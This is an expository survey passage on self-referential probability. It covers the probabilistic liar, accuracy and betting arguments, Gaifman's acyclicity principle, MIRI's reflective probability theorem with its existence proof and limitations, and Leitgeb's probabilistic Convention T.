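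Some of these consequences are more serious for Caie than others. The example of "L and L" adds little, since anyone who accepts his conclusion has already given up the rule that equivalent sentences get equal credence. Caie can exclude negative credences by stipulation, but then accuracy no longer explains why credences should lie between 0 and 1. The dependence on the score is more serious because he cannot say definitely what a rational person should believe about δ until he has defended a particular score.

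Campbell-Moore's own proposal follows Konek and Levinstein, who separate the accuracy of adopting a credence from the accuracy of the credence itself. They argue that beliefs should fit the world, and that changing the world to fit a belief doesn't count in the belief's favor. With the truth value of L held fixed, the coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) is more accurate than Caie's pair (0.5, 1), just as it would be for Goldbach's conjecture. Its total error is 1.125 rather than 1.25 if L is true, and 0.125 rather than 0.25 if L is false. But anyone who moves from (0.5, 1) to (0.25, 0.75) makes L true, so her error rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

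Holding the facts fixed also requires deciding which facts to hold fixed. A person could use her own credences to calculate the expected error of every alternative. Because the squared loss is proper, any coherent credences would then have the lowest expected error. Campbell-Moore thinks this test is too lenient. In her example, Sophie is certain that a coin has landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie's credences are coherent and pass the test, even though her credence in heads is actually 0.

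Campbell-Moore prefers to let the person's present credences determine the facts. If someone has credence 1/3 in L and 2/3 in not-L, then L is true, and the most accurate credences for that fact are (1, 0). Once the person adopts those, L is false and the most accurate credences are (0, 1), but adopting these makes L true again. No pair of ordinary credences is the most accurate for the facts it determines, so this standard avoids Caie's conclusion but never gives a final answer. Campbell-Moore finds stable answers only by departing from classical logic or from credences that are single numbers. She claims only that the usual accuracy standard looks more tenable than it did before. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a credence in L should be treated as representing the facts or as bringing them about.

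### Betting and calibration

Another common argument for coherence is that incoherent credences expose a person to a sure loss in betting. With L, every credence exposes her to one. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if L is true, and she will buy or sell it at a price equal to her credence. If her credence is 0.6, L is false, and she loses 0.6 by buying. If it is 0.4, L is true, and she loses 0.6 by selling, because she receives 0.4 and must pay 1. Her smallest possible loss is 0.5, at a credence of 0.5.

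Caie proposed that a person who cannot avoid such losses should minimise them if possible. If the bets are separate, the credences (0.5, 1) do this, since she loses 0.5 on L and nothing on not-L, whereas at (0.5, 0.5) she can lose 0.5 on each. However, if she buys both tickets at (0.5, 1), she pays 1.5 and gets back 1, but she would break even at (0.5, 0.5). Campbell-Moore proves that no pair of credences minimises the loss on all three of these purchases, so anyone who follows the proposal has to choose which bets count. Caie himself gives betting arguments about rational belief no weight, and Campbell-Moore suggests that a person in this position should not bet at her credences.

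Caie's *Calibration and Probabilism* (2014) discusses an argument by Bas van Fraassen. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains it with a pack of cards. A credence of 1/4 that one particular card is a diamond cannot match the frequency of truths for that card alone, which is either 0 or 1, but it does match once we add the other 51 cards. Van Fraassen held that a person is irrational if she can work out in advance that no such extension would make her credences match, and he derived the requirement that credences be coherent from this principle. No extension makes a credence in L match, because sentences like L are all true if they all get the same credence below 0.5, and all false if they all get a higher one. By this principle, anyone with any credence in L is therefore irrational.

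Caie rejects the principle because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. In a comment under Mahtani's post, he says that someone who wants credences to match frequencies should ask for the closest possible match, and that the resulting credences are sometimes incoherent. For sentences like L, the closest match is again a credence of 0.5 in each sentence and 1 in its negation.

Mahtani prefers to judge credences separately from the person who has them. If Annie gives 0.5 to the version of L about her, a friend can give that sentence 0 and its negation 1 and be exactly right, so the only problem with the friend's credences is that Annie cannot have them and be right. Caie calls this the best way to rescue van Fraassen's argument. But he doubts that it should matter whether credences could be calibrated unless calibration is a goal, and Annie cannot reach that goal.

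### A paradox for rational credence

Caie's and Campbell-Moore's examples concern the credences that a person actually has, but a similar problem arises for the credences she ought to have. According to a principle called Rational Reflection, one's credence in A should be r, given that the rational credence in A is r. Many philosophers reject this principle as too strong. Schechter derives a paradox from the much weaker principle that the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is 0. This weaker principle is hard to deny, because it would be odd to give any credence to a claim combined with the statement that the claim deserves none.

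Now let K be equivalent to "the rational credence in K is 0".

1. By the principle, the rational credence in "K, and the rational credence in K is 0" is 0.
2. The two halves of that sentence are equivalent, so the whole is equivalent to K, and the rational credence in K is 0.
3. This result is equivalent to K, so we have proved K.
4. The rational credence in a sentence we have proved is not 0, which contradicts step 2.

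The derivation does not assume that every sentence is true or false, so the usual response to the liar, treating it as neither, does not directly block it. Schechter considers restricting the principle to sentences that have a rational credence, but then some apparently meaningful sentences have no rational credence. Accepting the contradiction does not help with a related paradox, which yields credence 1 in any sentence. He thinks giving up the principle may be the best option, but it practically means giving up the search for any link between a person's credences and her opinion of what they should be.

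A computable predictor escapes this paradox in the same way as it escapes the liar, because its output may simply be wrong.

### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

Caie treats having a credence as an act with consequences. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, examines acts that undermine their own reasons. In his example, Mr. Z. offers Adam one or both of two boxes with $10 in each, and promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam trusts Mr. Z. completely. Taking only one box looks irrational, so it seems to earn the bonus. But taking one box in order to earn the bonus is rational, so it doesn't earn the bonus, and the same reasoning applies to taking both. Gaifman compares this puzzle to the liar. The counterpart of the truth-teller is a bonus for acting rationally. Adam can expect and receive that bonus, but it gives him no extra reason to do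 anything.

Gaifman's solution is that a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but not to her choosing among them. He allows an exception when what matters is how other people will interpret the choice. Adam must therefore ignore the bonus and take both boxes, because $20 is more than $10. Anyone can check afterwards whether he met Mr. Z.'s condition, but Adam cannot use the condition as a reason while deciding.

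The same principle excludes forecasts of one's own decision. Eve is considering a loan to a friend. Cassandra, who has an excellent record, advises against it and predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. If Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8, the loan has an expected value of −0.86 on Gaifman's figures, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's prediction wrong. If Eve therefore lowers the weight to 0.7, the expected value becomes +0.36, so she should lend, which would prove the prediction right. Gaifman answers that Eve cannot use Cassandra as a guide to this choice and also use the choice as evidence about Cassandra, and that she should refuse.

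Gaifman wrote about choices, and what his principle implies for L depends on whether we regard a credence as a belief or as an output. A belief should rest on reasons to think the sentence true or false. The principle would exclude the reason "L is false, because my credence in it will be 0.5", since it refers to the very credence it is meant to support. Adam still has the $20 to consider, but once this reason is excluded, nothing is left to support any credence in L. The natural conclusion is to have no credence in L, and Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgment on the probabilistic liar.

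Gaifman distinguishes making something true from choosing to make it true, and he allows reasons to refer to the first. "If the output is 0.5, L is false" describes an effect of the output, not the reason for choosing it, so a system that selects outputs by their loss does not break the principle. Such a system also cannot suspend judgment if it has to return a number.

### Scoring a sentence and its negation separately

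A trainer who computes both labels from the predictor's actual answers and adds the two losses is using Caie's standard, whether or not that standard is right for human belief. Under this scoring, requiring coherent answers exactly doubles the lowest possible total loss on a liar sentence and its negation. The answer to the negation affects neither label, so the best answer to it is its truth value. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the answers (0.3, 1) give a total loss of 0.09, while the coherent answers (0.3, 0.7) give 0.18. If the trainer instead takes the labels from an earlier set of answers and scores new answers against them, the facts stay fixed, as Campbell-Moore recommends, but the labels may be wrong for the new answers.

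The trainer can enforce coherence by asking only about the sentence and assigning its negation 1 minus the answer. This prevents the predictor from contradicting itself, but it discards the information in a separate answer about the negation. In the pair (0.3, 1), the answer of 1 for the negation is correct, and subtracting it from 1 gives the liar's correct label, 0.

However, incoherence does not always help. Let N be equivalent to "the predictor gives N a lower probability than it gives the negation of N". Both answers then affect the labels. The total loss is lowest, at 0.5, when the predictor gives both sentences a probability of 0.5. These answers are coherent. N is false because the probabilities are equal, but neither probability indicates this.

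## A probability predicate that can apply to itself

Accuracy and coherence conflict on the liar, but a coherent function can still be right about its own values, up to an error smaller than any positive fraction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved this in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They found the result at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of advanced AI. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the participants spent a week showing that successive versions of Christiano's idea failed, and then, a day after the workshop was due to end, found one that seemed to work.

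MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) excerpts the draft's introduction, which discusses Tarski's remedy of a metalanguage and also considers treating sentences such as the liar as neither true nor false. Under that second approach, no predicate in the language can test whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless self-referential sentences become undefined too. The draft instead gives up the truth predicate and keeps a probability predicate, a symbol in a language that stands for the probability function defined on that same language. It argues that little is lost, because we already have to treat most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

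### Probabilities as weights on models

A formal sentence is true or false in a model, which is a structure that fixes what the symbols refer to. "7 + 5 = 12" is true in every model of Peano arithmetic, but the continuum hypothesis is true in some models of set theory and false in others. Let T be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic. The draft's definition of coherence starts from a measure μ, which distributes a total weight of 1 over models. A function P is coherent if some μ satisfies

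P(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}) for every sentence φ.

The continuum hypothesis has probability 0.4 if the models in which it is true have 0.4 of the total weight. If all the weight is on models of T, every theorem of T has probability 1.

This definition rules out the simple policy of giving 1/2 to every sentence that T leaves undecided. A comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives three claims that set theory without the axiom of choice does not decide: the axiom of choice is false; the axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false; the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are both true. These claims exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot all be 1/2.

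We can also start from the probabilities and recover the weights. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the draft's method, which builds a theory at random by going through all the sentences in a fixed order. If the choices so far do not settle a sentence φ, the method adds φ with its conditional probability given those choices, and otherwise adds its negation. The result is a complete theory, meaning one that settles every sentence, and it contains φ with probability P(φ). Every consistent theory has a model, so the procedure also distributes weight over models.

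The draft claimed that three conditions are enough to make P coherent: tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Readers of the *Walkthrough* could not derive P(φ and ψ) = P(ψ and φ) and rightly suspected that the conditions were too weak. Suppose we double a coherent function's value on every sentence whose leftmost conjunct is not a tautology. All three conditions still hold, because adding a conjunct on the right leaves the leftmost one unchanged, but some values now exceed 1. Separately requiring that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities fixes this. Any function that comes from weights on models meets this requirement, so the mistake does not affect the main result.

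### Exact and inexact reflection

We now add a new symbol, Pr, to the language of T. P(φ) is the number that the function P assigns to φ, whereas Pr(⌜φ⌝) is an expression that can occur inside sentences. Coherence alone does not require the two to match. A coherent function could give probability 1 to both φ and "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 0".

A reflection principle connects them by demanding that P be right, exactly or nearly, about its own values. The exact version requires, for every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b, that

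a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent function satisfies it. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1.

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. Then P(G) lies between −1 and 1, so P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) lies between −1 and 1". That implies G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So P(G) = 1, and P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". It also gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 0", because P(G) is in fact above 0. Reading the principle from right to left, we get P(G) < 1, another contradiction.

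The authors keep only the left-to-right half:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

A coherent function is reflective if it satisfies this weaker principle and gives probability 1 to the theorems of T. The second step above is no longer valid, so G does not produce a contradiction. The first step is still valid, so every reflective function gives G probability 1. Such a function also gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1", even though P(G) is 1. This error is smaller than any positive fraction, because the function also gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 0.999" and to every similar statement with more nines.

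The weaker principle also has a converse form, with closed intervals:

if P(a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that P(φ) is above b. Then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) > b" and 0 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between a and b". The case where P(φ) is below a is similar. So if P gives any positive probability to Pr(⌜φ⌝) lying in a closed interval, that interval contains P(φ). For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001" and 0 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) is at least 0.7001". The principle does not fix the probability of "Pr(⌜φ⌝) is exactly 0.7".

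### The liar's probability equals its threshold

Let L be the probabilistic liar with rational threshold c, where 0 < c ≤ 1, so that T proves L ↔ Pr(⌜L⌝) < c. For a reflective P, two of the three cases lead to contradictions.

- If P(L) > c, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜L⌝) > c". L is false if that is so, and therefore P(L) = 0.
- If P(L) < c, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜L⌝) < c", which is equivalent to L. Therefore P(L) = 1.

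So P(L) = c. If the threshold c is 0.3, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜L⌝) lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001", but it doesn't settle whether the value is below 0.3. L is equivalent to "Pr(⌜L⌝) < 0.3", so that statement also gets probability 0.3, and "Pr(⌜L⌝) is 0.3 or slightly more" gets the other 0.7. Under the exact principle, P(L) = 0.3 would rule out "Pr(⌜L⌝) < 0.3", and the contradiction would return.

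The actual value, P(L) = 0.3, is not below 0.3, so if Pr stands for the function P, as its designers intended, L is false and its label is 0. The theorem shows that 0.3 is a consistent probability for L, but not that it is accurate. For this threshold, 0.3 is also the answer with the lowest squared loss. With a threshold of 0.8, however, a reflective function must answer 0.8, while a predictor gets a far lower loss by answering just below 0.8, which makes the sentence true.

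### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, a researcher who had worked on similar ideas, objected in the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that a one-way principle may be too weak. Tarski's equivalence has two halves, "if A, then A is true" and "if A is true, then A". Theories of truth that keep only the first half can count both a sentence and its negation as true. Demski saw the same pattern in the draft and asked what prevents P from assigning probability 1 to every statement of the form "Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between a and b", which would satisfy the principle trivially.

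A coauthor of the draft replied that coherence prevents it. A coherent P cannot give probability 1 to both "Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 0.4" and "Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 0.6", because no number satisfies both. The converse form follows, which gives the missing direction except at endpoints. Demski accepted the answer. The remaining discrepancies are strict inequalities that are false but get probability 1, such as "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1", and non-strict inequalities that are true but get probability less than 1, such as "Pr(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.3".

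Another reader asked whether a better principle was possible, perhaps one with closed intervals in both directions. The authors had tried closed intervals without success. The obvious version fails on the liar sentence L. If P(L) = c, then P(L) is in the closed interval from c to c, so P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜L⌝) = c", and L gets probability 0. The author who had replied to Demski would have preferred exact statements but considered the loss modest, and compared it to the way programmers never rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

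### The existence proof

The arguments so far show what properties a reflective function must have if one exists. The draft proves that one exists, by finding a fixed point among all the coherent functions.

1. Let A be the set of coherent functions on the extended language that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. Each function is a point in a space with one coordinate for every sentence, and each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. A is nonempty, because T has a model and we can put all the weight on it. A is convex, because any mixture of two distributions of weight over models is another such distribution. A is also compact, which in this infinite-dimensional space plays the part of "closed and bounded".
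2. For each function Q in A, collect all the sentences "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" for which Q(φ) does lie strictly between a and b. These are Q's reflection axioms, and together they describe Q to every finite precision.
3. Let F(Q) be the set of functions in A that give probability 1 to all of Q's reflection axioms. F(Q) is nonempty, because T places no restrictions on Pr and we can interpret the symbol as Q. It is convex, because if two functions give a sentence probability 1, so does any mixture of them.
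4. The map F has a closed graph. Suppose that functions Qₙ approach Q, that functions Pₙ approach P, and that each Pₙ belongs to F(Qₙ). If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b for all large n, so Pₙ gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b". The limit P then does too. Hence P belongs to F(Q).
5. By Kakutani's theorem there is a P that belongs to F(P). It gives probability 1 to its own reflection axioms, which is the weaker reflection principle.

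The fourth step depends on the intervals being open. If a number is in an open interval, so is every number close enough to it. This fails for the closed interval from a to b, which contains b but no number above b, however close.

For the liar with threshold c, we can track just the probability of L. If Q(L) is below c, Q's reflection axioms imply L, so every function in F(Q) gives L probability 1. If Q(L) is above c, they all give it 0. If Q(L) is exactly c, the axioms only require Pr(⌜L⌝) to be within every positive rational distance of c. L is true in some models of these axioms and false in others, so we can give L any probability from 0 to 1 by weighting the models differently. The map therefore drops from 1 to 0 at c, where its value is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and c is its only fixed point.

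Commenters under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also corrected this part of the draft. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, and they pointed to later versions that cover infinite-dimensional ones. They found a more serious mistake in the statement of the theorem, where a missing prime mark limited reflection to sentences of the original language, without Pr. That version is trivial, since we can pick a single model of T, give 1 to the sentences true in it and 0 to the rest, and interpret Pr accordingly. The proof covered the extended language, where G and the liars rule out the trivial solution.

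### Truth-tellers and Löb's theorem

Let H be the probabilistic truth-teller with threshold c between 0 and 1, so that T proves H ↔ Pr(⌜H⌝) > c. If P(H) is above c, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) > c", and so P(H) = 1. If P(H) is below c, the same reasoning gives P(H) = 0. So P(H) must be 0, c or 1. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 blog post, derived these three values and found no obvious way to narrow them down.

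A small change to the existence proof shows that all three are possible. To get P(H) = 1, replace A by the functions in A that give H probability 1. If Q is one of these, its reflection axioms include "Pr(⌜H⌝) > c", so every function in F(Q) also gives H probability 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The same change works for 0. To get P(H) = c, start from functions that give H probability c. Their reflection axioms have models with Pr(⌜H⌝) slightly above c, where H is true, and models with Pr(⌜H⌝) at or slightly below c, where H is false. Putting weight c on the models where H is true gives a suitable member of F(Q). The correct label is 1 if P(H) = 1, and 0 if P(H) is 0 or c, since neither is above c. So the reflection principle leaves the truth-teller as undetermined as before, and also allows a third probability, c, that doesn't match the correct label.

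Löb's theorem, however, settles the truth-teller about proof, a sentence equivalent to "T proves this sentence". The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves θ, then θ", then T proves θ. The truth-teller is therefore provable in T, and it is true if T's theorems are true. *Meditations* began as an attempt to settle the probabilistic truth-teller in the same way.

The theorem also implies that T cannot endorse its own proofs in general, because T can prove "if T proves θ, then θ" only when it already proves θ. This limit was the original motivation for *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which describes the problem for an AI that builds a successor. If the AI must first prove that the successor's mathematics is sound, it can approve only a successor with weaker mathematics than its own, and this loss repeats with each generation.

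The informal version of Löb's argument uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. *Meditations* tries the same argument with probabilities. For any sentence θ, let C be equivalent to "if Pr(⌜C⌝) > 0, then Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1".

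1. Suppose P(C) > 0. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜C⌝) > 0".
2. C and "Pr(⌜C⌝) > 0" together imply "Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1", so P gives that statement a positive probability.
3. By the converse form of the principle, P(θ) = 1.

We have shown that if P(C) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is what C means when Pr stands for P. In the informal argument, we would next conclude C. That step fails here because C is equivalent to "Pr(⌜C⌝) = 0 or Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1", and the reflection principle guarantees probability 1 only for true strict inequalities, not for equalities. *Meditations* tried variants with small margins of error, and the argument failed in each.

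Now let θ be "0 = 1". Then P(θ) = 0, so the three steps imply P(C) = 0. C is then true, because its condition "P(C) > 0" is not met. A reflective function therefore gives a true sentence probability 0 and has a squared loss of 1, the maximum. *Meditations* considers this no worse than the liar, but for labelling it is considerably worse. A predictor that answered 0.001 would make its own version of C false and have a loss of 0.000001. The reverse error occurs with G, which is false but gets probability 1.

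Löb's theorem does not carry over to these probabilities. Take θ to be "0 = 1" again. A reflective P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜θ⌝) < 1/2", and therefore also to "if Pr(⌜θ⌝) ≥ 1/2, then θ". If the theorem did carry over, P(θ) would have to be 1, but it is 0. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. This removes one obstacle to self-trust, but a reflective P still gives low probability to the general claim that it is reliable.

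### Reflection from the inside

The reflection principle is a statement about P from outside the language, but we can also write a version inside the language by replacing P with Pr. Let R be the sentence "Pr is coherent and satisfies the weaker principle for every sentence and every rational interval." The draft shows that a reflective P cannot give R probability 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* strengthens this by showing that P must give R probability 0.

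The sentence G gives a short proof that P(R) = 0. Suppose that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1 in some model where R is true. By the inner reflection principle, Pr gives probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1 by inner coherence, which is a contradiction. Therefore Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1 in every model where R is true, and G is false in all of them. But P(G) = 1, so P assigns probability 0 to the set of models in which G is false, and P(R) = 0.

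This blocks a natural way to build trust. The post's author had hoped to give R a small positive probability and then condition on it, repeatedly if necessary, so that the system became more confident in its own reflection each time. Conditioning can't help when the starting probability is 0. The post also reports that a reflective function can give probability 1 to its own coherence, and that another coherent function can give probability 1 to both its own coherence and the inner principle but is not reflective from the outside. The post does not include proofs of these two claims.

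One commenter under the post recalled that Christiano had a proof that an inner principle with a fixed margin of error is impossible if the margin is small enough. Someone replied with a sketch of how a liar-like sentence might show this, and asked others to check it for loopholes. Letting the margin vary from sentence to sentence might help, but nobody had a rule for choosing it. The general statement of reflection still gets probability 0, even though each of its instances gets probability 1.

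### No algorithm, and a limited set of axioms

The proof shows that a reflective function exists but doesn't give a way to compute one. No computable function can be coherent in this sense, whether or not it satisfies the reflection principle, because a coherent function must assign 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence T refutes. According to a comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, no computable function can even assign more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and less than 1/2 to every refutable sentence.

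Any computable function fails this demand on its own liar sentence with threshold 1/2. Peano arithmetic proves that sentence if the function gives it a probability below 1/2, and refutes it otherwise. One reader showed that the existence proof does not need the axiom of choice, so the proof is constructive in one sense, but it does not provide an algorithm. *Logical Induction* later gave a computable method by requiring the right probabilities only in the limit.

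The theorem also restricts T to the original language, so any axiom schemas in T do not cover formulas that contain Pr. An axiom schema is a pattern that produces one axiom for each formula of the language. Examples are induction in Peano arithmetic and the axiom of set theory that lets us pick out the members of a given set that satisfy some condition. We therefore cannot use T alone to prove a claim about Pr(⌜φ⌝) for all φ by induction, or to form the set of all sentences with probability above 1/2.

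The commenter who raised this point also proposed a repair, which is to let T contain Pr as long as T is consistent with the reflection axioms of every coherent function. Set theory with Pr in its schemas should qualify, because we can take a standard model and interpret Pr as any function we like. One of the authors first thought the proposal covered a much stronger axiom, under which any condition defines a set. That axiom would yield a set S of all sets that do not belong to themselves, and the probability that S belongs to itself would have to be 1/2, which is not the value most coherent functions give it. After the commenter explained that the proposal covered only subsets of a given set, the author agreed that it seemed to work. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* mentions hopes for a probabilistic set theory with the stronger axiom, but describes that work as being at an even earlier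 stage.

### Nonstandard models

G gets probability 1, and so do "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 0.9", "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 0.99" and so on. No ordinary real number below 1 is greater than every number in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, .... But T has nonstandard models, whose numbers include some larger than every ordinary whole number. The reciprocal of such a number is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In these models, Pr(⌜G⌝) can be 1 minus an infinitesimal.

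*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that a reflective function has to rely on models of this kind. The proof uses countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. This rule implies that if each statement in an infinite list has probability 1, then the probability that they are all true is also 1. The statements about Pr(⌜G⌝) form such a list, so the theories in which Pr(⌜G⌝) is infinitesimally below 1 have a total probability of 1. Complete theories that describe the ordinary whole numbers, and in which Pr stands for an ordinary function, get probability 0.

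The same post offers a partial remedy. It drops countable additivity and requires the sum rule only for finite lists. It then constructs a measure on the standard theories that agrees with P on every sentence and still satisfies a version of the reflection principle. But G still gets probability 1, because the probabilities of sentences are unchanged.

The probability cannot all fall on one nonstandard model either. Commenters under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* sketched an argument that any sentence φ with positive probability can be split into two less probable parts. Choose a rational number p between one third and two thirds of P(φ), and let ψ be equivalent to "φ is true and Pr(⌜φ and ψ⌝) < p". As with the liar, P must give "φ and ψ" the probability p, so "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" each get at most two thirds of P(φ). We can repeat this on either part, so no single complete theory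 has positive probability.

An infinitesimal error about Pr can lead to large errors about ordinary events. One example is the procrastination paradox, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes as incorrect reasoning that lets an agent put off an important task forever. Benja Fallenstein wrote a technical report on the paradox in probabilistic logic. Suppose an agent has to press a button at least once, on any day. Let Eₙ be the sentence "the agent presses the button on some day after day n". The agent presses the button on day n if and only if Pr(⌜Eₙ⌝) is below 0.9.

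1. Suppose that P(Eₙ) is below 0.9 for some n. Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, so P(Eₙ₊₁) is below 0.9 as well.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜Eₙ₊₁⌝) < 0.9", and so to the agent's pressing the button on day n + 1.
3. Then P(Eₙ) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. So P(Eₙ) is at least 0.9 for every n.

An agent that follows this rule with the actual values of P never presses the button, yet on every day P assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to the agent pressing it later. This is possible because a nonstandard model contains days that come after every ordinary day. A trainer would label every Eₙ with 0, and P's squared loss on each is at least 0.81.

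Infinitesimals also cause trouble when we divide one by another. A comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent that can take a certain 5, or an option that pays 10 if the liar with threshold 0.1 is false and nothing if it is true. P gives this liar probability 0.1, so the second option looks worth 9, and since the liar is false, it would pay 10. If the agent takes the 5, P gives probability 0 to its taking the second option, but Pr may give this an infinitesimal probability. The conditional probability of the liar, given that the agent takes the second option, is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle does not constrain. If the ratio is above 1/2, the second option seems to be worth less than 5, and taking the 5 looks justified to the agent. Another commenter had run into similar cases and doubted that a stronger principle could exclude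 them.

A commenter offers a more favourable reading of nonstandard models, in which an agent computes an endless sequence of approximations to P. A nonstandard model can represent the whole sequence by a single function Pr, and P(φ) is then the ordinary number infinitesimally close to Pr(⌜φ⌝). On this reading, "Pr(⌜G⌝) is infinitesimally below 1" means that the approximations approach 1 from below without reaching it. The commenter called the idea handwavy, and it does not help with the button, since the agent does not press it on any ordinary day.

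Theories of truth with more than two truth values have a similar drawback. *Infinitesimally False* discusses one based on Łukasiewicz logic, in which a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In *Saving Truth from Paradox*, the philosopher Hartry Field called this theory the most successful he had considered up to that point in the book, but he rejected it because Greg Restall had shown that a version with quantifiers is ω-inconsistent. An ω-inconsistent theory proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each ordinary number separately, that this number lacks it. *Infinitesimally False* argues that Field gave up the theory too hastily.

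## Probability within theories of truth

The reflective functions in the previous section don't use a truth predicate. Several philosophers have instead added probabilities to theories of truth that already deal with the liar sentence. One theory assigns the liar a probability of exactly 1/2, another assigns it only the range from 0 to 1, and in a third the axioms don't determine its probability.

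### The same probability for a sentence and its truth

Tarski showed that no consistent theory proves Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of its own language. Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, asks for less. A sentence and the claim that it is true must get the same rational degree of belief:

P(φ) = P(Tr(⌜φ⌝)) for every sentence φ, including those that contain Tr.

The liar sentence λ is equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), so coherence gives P(λ) = 1 − P(Tr(⌜λ⌝)). By the convention, P(Tr(⌜λ⌝)) = P(λ), so P(λ) = 1/2. This does not bring back Tarski's contradiction, because two sentences can have equal probabilities and opposite truth values, as "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" do for a fair coin. The truth-teller is equivalent to the claim that it is true, so the convention holds trivially for it and allows any probability.

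Leitgeb used the revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed, to show that some coherent function satisfies the convention for all sentences at once. We start with a guess about which sentences are true, for example that none are. At stage 0 we evaluate every sentence, reading "true" as "true according to the guess". The sentences that come out true become the guess for stage 1, and so on.

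| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Long-run frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "0 = 0" is true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liar λ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| λ is true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Truth-teller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The liar alternates between true and false forever. The truth-teller keeps its initial value, so its frequency would be 1 if we had first guessed that it was true.

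Leitgeb takes a sentence's probability to be the frequency with which it is true over the stages. "φ is true" holds at stage n + 1 exactly when φ holds at stage n. The frequencies of φ and "φ is true" over the first n stages therefore differ by at most 1/n, so they have the same limit if they have one.

Some frequencies have no limit. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, construct a sentence that changes its truth value only at stages 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each run is twice as long as everything before it, so the frequency keeps swinging between 1/3 or less and 2/3 or more. For such cases Leitgeb uses a Banach limit, a rule that gives every bounded sequence a value, agrees with the ordinary limit where one exists, and gives the same value when the sequence is shifted by one place. The last property makes the convention hold for every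 sentence.

### What fails with countable additivity

Banach limits are additive for finite lists of mutually exclusive sentences but not for infinite ones. In arithmetic, the infinite version of additivity is called the Gaifman condition. It requires the probability of "some number has property φ" to be the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(n)" as n grows. Vann McGee's sentence δ, which is equivalent to "Trⁿδ is false for some n ≥ 1", violates this condition. Here Trⁿδ means "it is true that it is true that … δ", with n repetitions of "it is true that".

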